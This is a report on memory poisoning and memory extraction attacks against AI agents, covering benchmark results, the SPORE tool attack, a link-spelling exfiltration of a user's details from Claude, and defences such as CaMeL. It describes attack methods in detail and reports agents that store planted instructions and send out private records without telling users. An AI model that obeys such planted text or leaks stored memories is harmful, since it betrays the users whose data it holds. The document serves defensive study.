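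| Experience turned into procedure | A task the agent has finished, or an error it has recovered from | The model's judgement that the steps are worth reusing | A task includes a step that copies records to an outsider |

Only the explicit command has to contain an instruction to save something. A standing policy is often vague, such as "save anything relevant or important", so a false statement can satisfy it by looking useful.

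Summarisers tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can repeat a claim to make it more likely to survive in the summary. The attacker can also make the text long enough to fill the context window, which triggers summarisation while the malicious text is still in it. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that text from a malicious web page could enter the memory of Amazon's Bedrock agents through a session summary.

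A stored procedure may be the most harmful result, because the agent follows it step by step. Some agents also revise their procedures after using them. If a malicious step causes no error, such an agent treats the run as confirmation that the procedure works, and later revisions build on that step.

Dash and colleagues found that once the model decides to save content, typically nothing checks it before it is written to memory. The memory store also usually keeps no reliable record of where an entry came from. Once the clinics' assistant has saved the email's claim about the laboratory, the claim looks like information the assistant already had.

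### How often two agents stored the attacker's text

To measure these attacks, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent does a task that exposes it to the attacker's text, and a separate language model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's message, even if reworded. A user then asks something related in a new session, and the researchers check whether the stored message affects the response.

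The average "attack success rate" across the two agents was 50.46%, but this counts only the writes. Among the cases where the agent had stored the message, it affected the later session 41.05% of the time on average. The results varied a lot between agents and types of attack:

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used once stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used once stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
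| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition before a summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plain false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Malicious step in a procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

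If the two figures for each attack are multiplied and the results averaged, the overall success rate is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The headline average of 50.46% does not show this eightfold difference between the agents.

The model was the same, so the difference comes from the software around it. Hermes is more permissive about what it saves, and starts summarising its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw loads old memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Hermes's design helps with long projects because the agent remembers more without searching, but it also gives an attacker's text more chances to be stored and used.

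OpenClaw stored the command that waited for the user's agreement 67.9% of the time, compared with 18.3% for the immediate command. Waiting for agreement is the technique Rehberger used on Gemini, and it presumably works because a memory write that follows a user's "yes" looks authorised.

MPBench has some limits as a guide to real products. Dash and colleagues tested only one model, and in the tests with email, Slack and web browsing, they gave the agent the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted data rather than through a real tool call. The label may have made those attacks harder, though it's difficult to know by how much.

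### Why detectors miss plain false facts

Poisoned content arrives in the same emails and web pages as an ordinary injection, but injection detectors don't reliably catch it. Dash and colleagues tested four existing defences. The best, PromptArmor, asks a large language model to look for injected instructions. It caught 67.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more often than attacks, at 53.3% and 23%.

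PromptArmor caught 84% of attacks with a recognisable pattern, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those without one. PIGuard, a smaller detector, caught 52% and 18%. In one attack without such a pattern, a network manual describes re-entering a password on a certain website as standard procedure. The sentence contains no command, and real manuals contain many like it. Whether it is dangerous depends on who runs the website, which the detector can't tell from the text, and document poisoning exploits much the same problem.

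Retraining helped only a little. After Dash and colleagues trained PIGuard on memory attacks, it caught 47% of those without a pattern, but the share of harmless texts it wrongly flagged rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. At that rate, the clinics' assistant would get about 5,300 false alarms a day if it read 100,000 passages.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested the effect of wording more directly. They wrote each attack in two ways, as a set of orders and as a polite description of false facts. The PromptArmor method, run with an OpenAI model, detected 85% of the orders and 6% of the polite versions. DataFilter detected no attacks of either kind.

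### Being stored and being used

Torres and colleagues sent their attacks by email and calendar invitation to five agents whose long-term memory already contained a simulated working week. On average across the agents and four language models, the attacker's content entered memory about 98% of the time. When a user later made a relevant request, the stored content changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time on average (the activation rate). In one example, the agent stored a false new email address for a colleague and later sent a message to it.

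An ordinary injection from AgentDojo served as a comparison. The agents stored it about as often, but it affected later sessions at most 16.7% of the time. They seldom retrieved it because its wording did not resemble users' later requests. An attacker therefore has to write an injection that the agent will retrieve as well as store, as with a planted document.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, developed a method for each stage. To get content stored, they used one language model to propose a reusable template and another to explain why attempts failed. The first model then used those explanations to revise the template. An attacker can insert any false memory into the finished template and hide the resulting text in almost any document.

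To get the memory retrieved, they reworded it to resemble likely future requests. For a false memory m and a list of n likely requests $q_1, \dots, q_n$, software looks for a rewording $\tilde{m}$ with the same meaning that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}\big(e(\tilde{m}),\, e(q_i)\big)$$

where e gives a text's embedding and sim is cosine similarity. A false memory about a preferred brand of blood-pressure monitor, for instance, could mention the conditions that doctors are likely to name when they ask for one. The attacker doesn't need to see the memory store, but does need to guess what the victim will ask.

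The researchers tried to plant 700 false memories using documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. Of these, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and 200 were meant to change what an agent does, for example where it sends files. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the 500 false memories about the user. The next table compares such write rates with the success rates of the whole attack, in which the assistant must store the memory, retrieve it in a later session and act on it.

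| Model | Stored: preferences and beliefs | Stored: agent actions | Whole attack: preferences and beliefs | Whole attack: agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 52.0% | 3.0% |

The whole-attack figures come from a smaller set of false memories, so they don't divide exactly into the write rates. For preferences and beliefs on GPT-5.5, the assistant stored 100% of this smaller set. A separate model that selects memories retrieved 95.0% of those, and the assistant used 61.1% of the retrieved ones:

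$$1.000 \times 0.950 \times 0.611 \approx 0.58$$

GPT-5.5 stored more of these memories than Gemini did but acted on fewer of them, so a ranking by write rate would have put the two in the wrong order.

These figures also apply only when the later request is related to the false memory. For unrelated requests, the whole attack succeeded at most 1% of the time for preferences and beliefs, and at most 5% for agent actions. If one in 20 of a doctor's requests concerned the subject of a poisoned memory, a 58% success rate would affect about 3% of the total. That is still a lot for one document, especially since these are the requests the attacker cares about.

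Some products put every stored memory into the context instead of selecting the relevant ones. With GPT-5.5, this raised the attack success rate for agent actions on unrelated requests from 2% to 11%. Selecting relevant memories thus gives some protection, even when it is not designed for security.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the hardest model to attack with false memories about agent actions. When it didn't store a memory, it often warned the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. When the other models didn't store one, they usually ignored the instruction without telling the user. The surrounding software also mattered, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a prompt and memory tool in the style of Anthropic's or Google's product.

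Pulipaka and colleagues then repeated some attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the figures are not success rates for new attacks. They show that the finished products had the same weakness as the researchers' imitations of them.

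An optimised warning in the system prompt reduced the write rate for preferences and beliefs from 95.0% to 6.2% on Kimi K2.6, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to the warning. On GPT-5.4, the same warning kept the rate at 2.6% under the adapted attack. As with ordinary injection, testing only the original attack would have made the warning look more effective on Kimi than it was.

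### One injection in five memory systems

Most of these tests cover a single later session. MemoryDojo, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, tests an agent over many. The benchmark joins tasks from AgentDojo into 155 sequences. Each task runs in a new session, but the agent's memory carries over. Of the sequences, 93 stay within one setting, such as banking or travel, and 62 mix settings. Half of the mixed sequences begin with a long history of harmless conversations.

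The attacker's text appears once, in a single tool result, normally during the first task. The researchers then check whether the memory system stored it, how often later tasks retrieve it, and how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. They ran the same sequences with five memory systems. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, in the sequences that stay within one setting:

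| Memory system | What it keeps | Poison stored | Later tasks that retrieve it | Acted on once retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% |
| Memora | Facts linked to past episodes | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% |
| Letta | Memory in several layers | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% |
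| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% |

For A-MEM, 89.84% of later tasks retrieved the poison and the agent acted on it in 23.39% of those. The share of all later tasks affected is therefore

$$0.8984 \times 0.2339 \approx 0.210$$

which matches the reported 21.02%. In 45.70% of the sequences, the attack affected at least one later task.

Graphiti stored the poison almost as often as A-MEM, but the poison affected about a third as many tasks. Graphiti keeps whole episodes but returns only short facts about how things are related, and these can leave out the attacker's instruction. In one banking test, the stored episode contained the poison word for word, but the returned facts did not include it. Mem0 stored less of the poison, probably because it saves selected facts from a session rather than the full text. Neither system was designed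 to stop attacks, so an attacker who studies them may find a wording that gets through.

Yang and colleagues tried this by having a language model rewrite the attack for each memory system after practice runs. The share of later tasks affected rose to 44.01% for A-MEM and from 15.30% to 46.26% for Letta, but only from 7.76% to 9.31% for Graphiti. Letta retrieved the rewritten attack only slightly more often than the original, but once it was retrieved, the agent acted on it 64.06% of the time, up from 23.59%.

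A poisoned memory can also lead to new ones. When an agent follows it, the memory system may save a record of what the agent did, and that record can steer a later task. With A-MEM, about 40% of the tasks that retrieved the poison retrieved at least one of these later records, sometimes alongside the original. Under the rewritten attack, the figure was about 63%. Deleting only the first malicious memory may therefore leave others behind.

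The attack was weaker in memories that already held a lot of harmless material. In the 31 sequences with a history, the agent started with about 50 earlier sessions, or roughly 500 messages. A-MEM then retrieved the poison in 37.98% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 12.27% of those:

$$0.3798 \times 0.1227 \approx 0.0466$$

The attack affected 4.66% of later tasks. The history alone does not explain the drop from 21.02%, because these sequences also mix different settings, and a banking instruction has little to do with a travel task. Compared with mixed sequences without a history, the main change was in retrieval, where the poison had to compete with more records, much as a planted document does when the retriever returns more passages.

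Poison that affects a small share of tasks can still affect many users. With Memora, it affected 5.32% of later tasks in the sequences with a history, but 45.16% of those sequences contained at least one affected task, compared with none for Letta.

### How realistic the attacks are

Torres and colleagues call the assumptions behind AgentPoison and MINJA impractical, because the attacker needs access to either the memory store or the agent. This is a good objection for a personal assistant, where using the agent would mean breaking into the owner's account. It is weaker for a shared assistant like the clinics', which gives every receptionist a login. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite Claude Tag, an Anthropic product for the workplace chat service Slack, as a real example of a shared agent. Claude Tag serves everyone in a channel and builds up memory from their messages.

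In earlier tests of MINJA, over 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded and about 70% of attacks changed the answer. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, a paper from January 2026, tested the attack on agents that answer questions about health records and found it much less effective when the memory already contained legitimate records, which fits MemoryDojo's results with a long history.

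Modern memory systems also rewrite what they store. Wang and colleagues tested both older attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA, on a personal assistant with 2,000 harmless memories. When the assistant stored text word for word, AgentPoison succeeded 72% of the time and MINJA 45%. With Mem0, which extracts facts, the rates were 2% and 3%. The extraction step often dropped AgentPoison's trigger as meaningless, saved it separately from the malicious content, or reworded it so that later requests no longer matched. MINJA succeeded less often because extraction broke up its chain of reasoning or lost part of it.

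That comparison is slightly unfair to AgentPoison, because Wang and colleagues tested it through conversation and it was designed for an attacker who writes directly to the store. Still, the result is a good reason not to apply the 2024 success rates to current products.

Extraction does not solve the problem, because Wang and colleagues also built an attack designed to survive it. Their trigger resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, since language models tend to copy names exactly when they summarise. A linking sentence makes the trigger and the false content depend on each other, so the memory system is more likely to save them as one fact. The attack succeeded 95% of the time with Mem0. It requires the trigger to appear in a later request, which the attacker might arrange by putting it in a document that the victim will ask about.

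Torres and colleagues raise a more specific objection to *Zombie Agents* (2026), an attack through malicious web pages. The attack needs the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, and they argue that simple deduplication would prevent this. They are probably right about identical copies, but removing exact duplicates did nothing against PoisonedRAG's documents, which were all worded differently. The objection also doesn't apply to attacks that need only one stored record, including the one by Torres and colleagues.

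The best evidence that these attacks are used in practice comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a practice they call recommendation poisoning in *Manipulating AI memory for profit*. Companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies.

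These companies' attempts were much simpler than the laboratory attacks, and Microsoft's count doesn't measure how many assistants later gave biased advice. Wider criminal use still seemed rare in November 2026. But unlike a malicious email, the buttons deliver the prompt to the assistant as the user's own message. If a doctor clicked such a button on a supplier's website, an assistant that accepted memory commands only from its users would still accept the button's command.

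## Stored records extracted by prompts (from 2024)

In memory extraction, an attacker tries to read an agent's memory, rather than poison it, by prompting the agent to reveal stored records. For example, a receptionist at one clinic could collect queries that name another clinic's patients. The first attacks of this kind targeted document indexes.

### Copying a document index

A language model can repeat any text in its context, including retrieved passages. In 2024 Zeng and colleagues showed that hand-written prompts could extract private data from retrieval systems this way. Qi and colleagues then tested for this weakness in a wider range of systems, according to *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*.

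Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, write the usual form of these prompts as

$$\text{Query} = \text{Anchor} \oplus \text{Command}$$

An extraction prompt combines an anchor, which is a word or passage that steers the retriever towards a subject, with a command to repeat the retrieved text. If the anchor is "diabetes", the retriever returns passages about diabetes and the model prints them. Each prompt can expose at most k passages, the number the retriever returns per query, so copying a whole index takes many different anchors. Qi and colleagues took their anchors from WikiQA, a public set of questions.

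Later attacks use what they have already extracted to choose the next anchor. RAG-Thief takes an extracted chunk and has a small language model write text that might come before or after it. This text tends to resemble the neighbouring chunks of the same document, so the retriever is likely to return them. IKEA moves from one concept to related ones, using embeddings to limit the size of each step.

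Agents make this harder because the model chooses a tool and writes its own search terms instead of passing the attacker's words straight to the retriever. It may reduce a detailed description of symptoms to "headache" and get the same records as before. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack called ToolSiphon to deal with this in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*. It words each request to fit the target tool better than similar tools. It also reuses names, identifiers and other specific values from earlier answers in the next request, because the model is less likely to drop these from its search terms. The requests look like ordinary questions that ask for plenty of evidence from the source.

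Across six datasets, ToolSiphon recovered an average of 74.3% of the source records when the attacker had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools, and 66.3% without them. Zang and colleagues did not try to bypass any permissions, so the agent was allowed to use all of this content in its answers. The harm comes from collecting so much of it. A competitor who rebuilt the clinics' guideline index one question at a time would hurt whoever compiled it, but not the patients. If the index also contained letters about patients, the same attack would seriously breach their privacy.

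### Other users' queries as the target

Agent memory is a more sensitive target than most document indexes because it contains what users typed. A doctor's question about treatment can reveal a patient's condition, and the doctor may not have expected anyone else to read the question.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* introduced MEXTRA, an attack on such memories by an ordinary user who knows roughly what the agent is for. The older extraction prompts worked poorly against these agents. A request to repeat the whole context is too vague when the context also contains long descriptions of tools, databases and procedures. Some agents also don't answer in prose, such as the shopping agent in these tests, which works by searching and clicking on a website and so can't print a list of records.

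A MEXTRA prompt therefore has two parts. The locator identifies the retrieved queries and requests them before anything else. The aligner specifies an output form that the agent can produce, which for the shopping agent means typing the old queries into the website's search box. The attacker doesn't ask for the stored solutions, because anyone with a query can easily get the agent to solve it again.

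The researchers had GPT-4 write 30 differently worded prompts for each agent. Both agents used GPT-4o and had 200 records in memory.

| Measure | Health-record agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Records retrieved per prompt | 4 | 3 |
| Different records retrieved by the 30 prompts | 55 | 27 |
| Different queries extracted | 50 | 26 |
| Prompts that extracted every query retrieved | 83% | 87% |
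| Queries extracted by prompts without an aligner | 36 | 6 |

The attack recovered a quarter of the health-record agent's stored queries and 13% of the shopping agent's. The aligner made less difference to the health-record agent because that agent runs code that can return text.

The paper measures efficiency by dividing the number of different queries extracted by the most that n prompts could have extracted:

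$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{queries extracted}}{n \times k}$$

This is 50 / (30 × 4), or about 0.42, for the health-record agent and 26 / (30 × 3), or about 0.29, for the shopping agent.

The attacker's 30 prompts to the health-record agent retrieved 120 records in total, but only 55 different ones, and 50 of those 55 leaked. The efficiency of 0.42 is low mainly because the prompts often retrieved the same records again.

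### How the retriever affects the leak

The similarity measure explains much of the difference between the two agents. The health-record agent originally used edit distance and leaked 50 queries, but it leaked only 20 when the researchers switched it to cosine similarity. The shopping agent originally used cosine similarity and leaked 26, which rose to 46 with edit distance. This is probably because 30 versions of the same request have nearly the same meaning, so their embeddings are close together and retrieve the same records. Edit distance depends on length and wording, which vary more between versions.

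An attacker who works out which similarity measure the agent uses can write more varied prompts. They can vary the length if the agent uses edit distance, or add words for different subjects, such as "furniture" or "electronic products", if it uses cosine similarity. When the researchers sent 50 prompts to the shopping agent using cosine similarity, adding such words increased the number of different records retrieved from 35 to 84. Not all of these leaked, partly because the extra words could weaken the request for stored queries.

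Larger memories leaked more queries. With edit distance, 30 prompts extracted 31 queries from a health-record memory of 50 records, 50 from a memory of 200, and 59 from a memory of 500. These totals support the paper's conclusion that a larger memory is riskier, but the share extracted fell from 62% to 25% to 12%, so any one record was less likely to leak. That would give the clinics' patients little protection if the attacker could keep sending prompts. In the tests, the number of extracted queries was still rising steadily at 50 prompts.

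Comparing leaks across models can also be misleading. With Llama 3 70B, the shopping agent leaked only 17 queries, largely because it struggled to produce usable output of any kind. It completed only 8% of its normal shopping tasks, compared with about 40% for the GPT models.

The researchers acknowledge that neither agent separated users or sessions, so the memory held everyone's records and any prompt could retrieve them. The results therefore apply to a pooled memory like the clinics', but not directly to an assistant that keeps a separate store for each person. The researchers also kept the memory fixed during the attack. In a live system, the attacker's own prompts might enter the memory and become the closest match for the next prompt, which could slow the attack.

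### Memory, documents and tools compared

Private text can leave an agent by several routes, but most studies test only one. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, tested several with the same method. They adapted the two memory agents from the MEXTRA study and built a small document system and a tool-using agent. They sent 30 prompts to each system, using five models, and repeated the tests five times. For each prompt, they checked whether any retrieved item leaked and whether all of them did. The ranges below cover the five models.

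| Route | At least one item leaked | Every retrieved item leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, both agents | 100% | 100% |
| Answers based on documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Arguments sent to a tool | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool results repeated to the user | 37–100% | 36–100% |

The 100% for memory means that every prompt extracted all three or four records retrieved for it, not that the attacker obtained all 200. Documents leaked often but seldom completely. Leakage through the tool routes depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek and GPT-4o leaked something almost every time, while the two MiniMax models and Qwen did so for 27% to 40% of prompts.

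When Huang and colleagues removed the explicit requests for private text from the tool prompts, the leak rate fell to 6.7% or less, so the leaks came mainly from the attack rather than the agent's normal work.

The table's comparison between memory and documents is uneven because the memories held 200 records, while the document and tool systems held only five items each and retrieved two at a time. Three of the models leaked a document on exactly 80% of prompts in every repetition, which suggests that the figure depends more on the particular prompts and the tiny collection than on how the models behave.

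Huang and colleagues also read 200 of the outputs by hand. They judged that 100 revealed something useful to an attacker, and 12 of those contained no exact copy of a stored item. An automatic check for exact copies would have missed these 12, even though a paraphrase of a patient's query can be as harmful as the original.

### A malicious tool that reads isolated memory

Giving each user a separate memory defends against MEXTRA, because an attacker who logs in as an ordinary user can then retrieve only their own records. Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory company Mem0 do this. The SPORE attack, which Gao and colleagues published in July 2026, gets around this separation by making the victim's own agent retrieve the records.

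In SPORE, the attacker publishes a tool, such as a weather service, that the victim's agent calls during a normal request. The malicious tools in the ContextLeak study stole text that was already in the context, whereas SPORE makes the agent fetch more text from memory. This works when the surrounding software automatically searches the user's stored records for ones similar to the latest input, and counts a tool result as input. The attacker, who writes the tool result, can therefore choose what the software searches for.

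The attacker could put an anchor and a command in every tool result, as in the attacks on document indexes. But the command has to be fairly long to make an agent call the tool again with stolen records. If every result contains the same long command, results with the anchors "health" and "finance" have similar embeddings and retrieve many of the same records.

SPORE avoids this by sending the command only once. The first tool result contains a command to call the tool again and pass along the conversation so far. This command stays in the context, so each later result can be just an anchor. The software retrieves the records closest to the anchor, and the agent sends them to the tool as arguments. The tool then picks another anchor. Platforms commonly stop an agent after 5 to 20 tool calls per request, so the last result contains an instruction to answer the user normally and resume later.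 That instruction can remain in the conversation or enter long-term memory.

To avoid retrieving the same records, SPORE alternates between a broad and a narrow search. In the broad search, it takes keywords from the stolen records and groups the records into clusters by their embeddings. It then scores each keyword a by its distance from the nearest cluster centre c:

$$S(a) = \min_{c}\,\big(1 - \cos(e(a), c)\big)$$

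where e(a) is the keyword's embedding. Suppose there are two clusters. A keyword with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to their centres scores 0.1, and one with similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.7. SPORE tries the second keyword first because it is more likely to lead somewhere new. The narrow search uses stolen records at the edge of a cluster as anchors, to find their neighbours. By default, SPORE switches between the two after four rounds without a new record.

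Gao and colleagues tested this on an agent using GPT-5-mini with 200 medical records in memory. When 200 user requests called the malicious tool, SPORE extracted 80.0% of the records. The researchers' adaptations of RAG-Thief, IKEA and MEXTRA for a malicious tool extracted 30.0%, 12.5% and 3.0%. These older attacks were designed for an attacker who types the queries, so the low figures don't mean that they are weak in general. Even when the researchers let the older attacks send the command separately, SPORE extracted nearly twice as many records.

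In one test, a user called a particular tool only occasionally, 20 times in all, and asked unrelated questions after each call in the same session. SPORE extracted 47.0% of the records. In another test, the user called the tool once and the instruction to resume entered long-term memory. SPORE then extracted 76.5% of the records over the next 200 questions, none of which needed the tool. The attackers had worded the stored instruction to match these everyday questions, such as what the user had planned the week before. With questions that resembled the instruction much less, SPORE still extracted 42.0%.

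Some victims might notice something wrong, because the agent properly answered only 61.5% of the user's requests in the test with 200 calls. SPORE also did less well on two real platforms, Dify and Coze, with Mem0 as the memory. Its extraction rates there ranged from 29.5% to 67.5%. Only three of the six results exceeded 50%, although Gao and colleagues write that most did.

A rule in the system prompt against sending out private data reduced the extraction rate from 80.0% to 32.5%. Filtering the tool results with another language model reduced it to 54.0%. Gao and colleagues recommend that the platform itself restrict which memories each tool can receive. Separate stores are still worth having, since they stop a receptionist from getting another user's records by asking for them. They don't control what an agent does with its own user's records after retrieving them.

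### How Claude spelled out its user's details

A demonstration the same month showed that an attacker may not need a malicious tool. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes how Paul got Claude, Anthropic's widely used assistant, to send details it had stored about him to a web server he controlled.

Claude kept a daily summary of what it had learned about a user and included it in every conversation. It could also search the user's past conversations. Paul wanted Claude to put some of this information into a web address and request the page, as in earlier attacks on other assistants. Anthropic had anticipated this and restricted Claude's tool for reading web pages. The tool accepted an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or a page Claude had already read linked to it.

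The rule about links left a gap because Paul controlled the links on his own site. His first page linked to one page for each letter of the alphabet, each of those linked to pages that added another letter, and so on. Claude could spell out a word by following links, and the server recorded each request. Claude followed the rules at every step because it never had to make up an address.

A choice among N links can carry up to log₂ N bits of information. With one link for each of the 26 letters and one for a hyphen, that is about 4.75 bits per request. This is slow but enough to leak short personal details such as "Ayush-paul", which took ten requests.

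Paul also had to give Claude a reason to do this. Simple injections were unreliable, and Claude found several of his cover stories suspicious. The one that worked was a coffee shop's website with a fake security check. The page told AI assistants that, to enter, they had to identify their users by following the alphabetical links. According to Willison (2026), Paul's server showed this page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the site would have had trouble finding it.

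Claude sent Paul's name, employer and home town and gave the user no sign of it. People often use their home town to answer a security question, so these details could help someone break into an account. One researcher attacked his own account and tried several approaches before one worked, so the result doesn't show how often the attack would work on other people.

Willison reports that Anthropic didn't pay Paul a reward because it said it had already found the problem internally. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links inside the pages it had read. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Les gens leur confient tout*, also reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw. The fix makes the tool less useful, since following links is a normal part of reading a website. But it works even if instructions on a page lead Claude to cooperate, because the tool will block the request.

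TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* describes another attack on Claude that reached past conversations, in which the security company Oasis combined three flaws. A link could open a new Claude chat with a prompt already filled in, part of which could be invisible to the user. When the user pressed Enter, Claude followed the hidden instructions to search earlier conversations for sensitive information and save it in a file. Claude's code could not connect to most outside servers, but it could reach Anthropic's own. The attacker included a key to their own Anthropic account so that Claude would upload the file there. The third flaw let an attacker disguise the link as one to Anthropic's website, for instance in a Google advertisement.

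Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* states that by publication, Anthropic had fixed the hidden prompts and was still working on the other issues. Anthropic's network restriction, like Microsoft's image rules in EchoLeak, allowed a trusted address through which an outsider could receive data.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (October 2025) had already described the upload route, in which an attacker steals data through Anthropic's file service. Anthropic closed the vulnerability report within an hour as outside the scope of its reward programme, but five days later it confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake.

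### Inferring memories from an agent's choices

All of these attacks make an agent send out stored information. Many newer systems turn old conversations into a short profile or a set of numbers, so there is less original text to steal. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which summarising reduced exact extraction of planted secrets by 64% to 76%, with almost no loss of useful memory.

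The paper's own attack, UMPeek, infers what an agent remembers from the choices it makes. The attacker is someone the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a service provider, and sends only ordinary requests. For example, the attacker might ask for a restaurant without mentioning diet. If the agent avoids places that mainly serve meat, UMPeek hypothesizes that the user is vegetarian. It repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then asks the agent to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet. Another vegetarian choice supports the hypothesis, because the original restaurant request can't explain it. Ordering meat without being told to counts against it.

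In the main tests, UMPeek's score for recovering information was more than six times that of the best rival attack. A lead this large is not very surprising, since existing extraction attacks target stored text, which these systems may not keep. UMPeek also recovered more than its rivals on three commercial memory services, where the researchers first confirmed that the services had stored the information.

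This kind of leak is hard to stop because a personalised agent is useful only if its memories affect what it does. If the clinics' assistant always asked for a room near dialysis equipment when booking a patient's appointments, the booking office could guess the diagnosis without seeing the patient's records. Filtering the agent's answers still left a substantial leak. A stronger defence that took earlier requests into account reduced the leak further but made the agent worse at personalised tasks.

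## Limiting what a deceived agent can do (from 2025)

Training, detectors and warning labels don't reliably stop a model from following an attacker's text. By 2025 researchers were putting more work into designs that limit the harm when a model is deceived. In these designs, ordinary software around the model checks each action before it happens and blocks harmful ones, even if the model requests them.

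In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that only this approach can guarantee that an agent never takes a forbidden action. They reason that an attacker can imitate any sign of where a text came from, and so can in principle fool any rule the model learns for telling commands from data. This argument would hold even if only one attack in a billion succeeded, so it doesn't show whether training is adequate in practice. The high success rates of adaptive attacks are better evidence that it isn't.

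### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed an early version of this idea, which uses two language models, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

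Suppose a nurse asks the clinics' assistant to summarise her latest email. The privileged model directs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the text under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name. When the privileged model requests a summary of VAR1, the controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then directs the controller to show VAR2 to the nurse. If the email contains an order to delete her inbox, the privileged model never receives that order, and the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no tool for deleting anything.

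The summary must also be kept out of the privileged model's context, because it could repeat the injection. Willison allowed an exception for answers from a fixed list. If the quarantined model only has to classify an email as "appointment", "invoice" or "other", the controller can check that the answer is one of those words and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. It also treats everything the user enters as trusted, including text that someone has tricked the user into pasting.

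### CaMeL

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found a further weakness, described in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make that model return a different address. The privileged model then follows the right steps but sends the document to the attacker.

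The DeepMind group designed CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to protect the data as well as the steps. The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no retrieved text. It uses these to write the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. For the request about Bob, the program would open the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.

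An interpreter, also ordinary software, then runs the program one step at a time. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must return a value of a predefined type, such as an email address. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so an address extracted from untrusted notes is also untrusted.

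Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, the policy might require the user's approval before the assistant sends email to an untrusted address. In the attack on Bob's document, the tags would show that the address came from the notes, so the user would have to approve the email.

The design may also help with privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model can be a small one that runs on the clinics' own computers. The company that runs the larger model would then never see the patient notes.

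*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, with "comparable" performance on ordinary tasks. "Comparable" seems a bit generous, since Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report a loss in task completion of up to 30% for CaMeL and similar designs on the same benchmark. They add that such comparisons are slightly unfair, because the protected agent has to finish without human help while the unprotected one may take any action.

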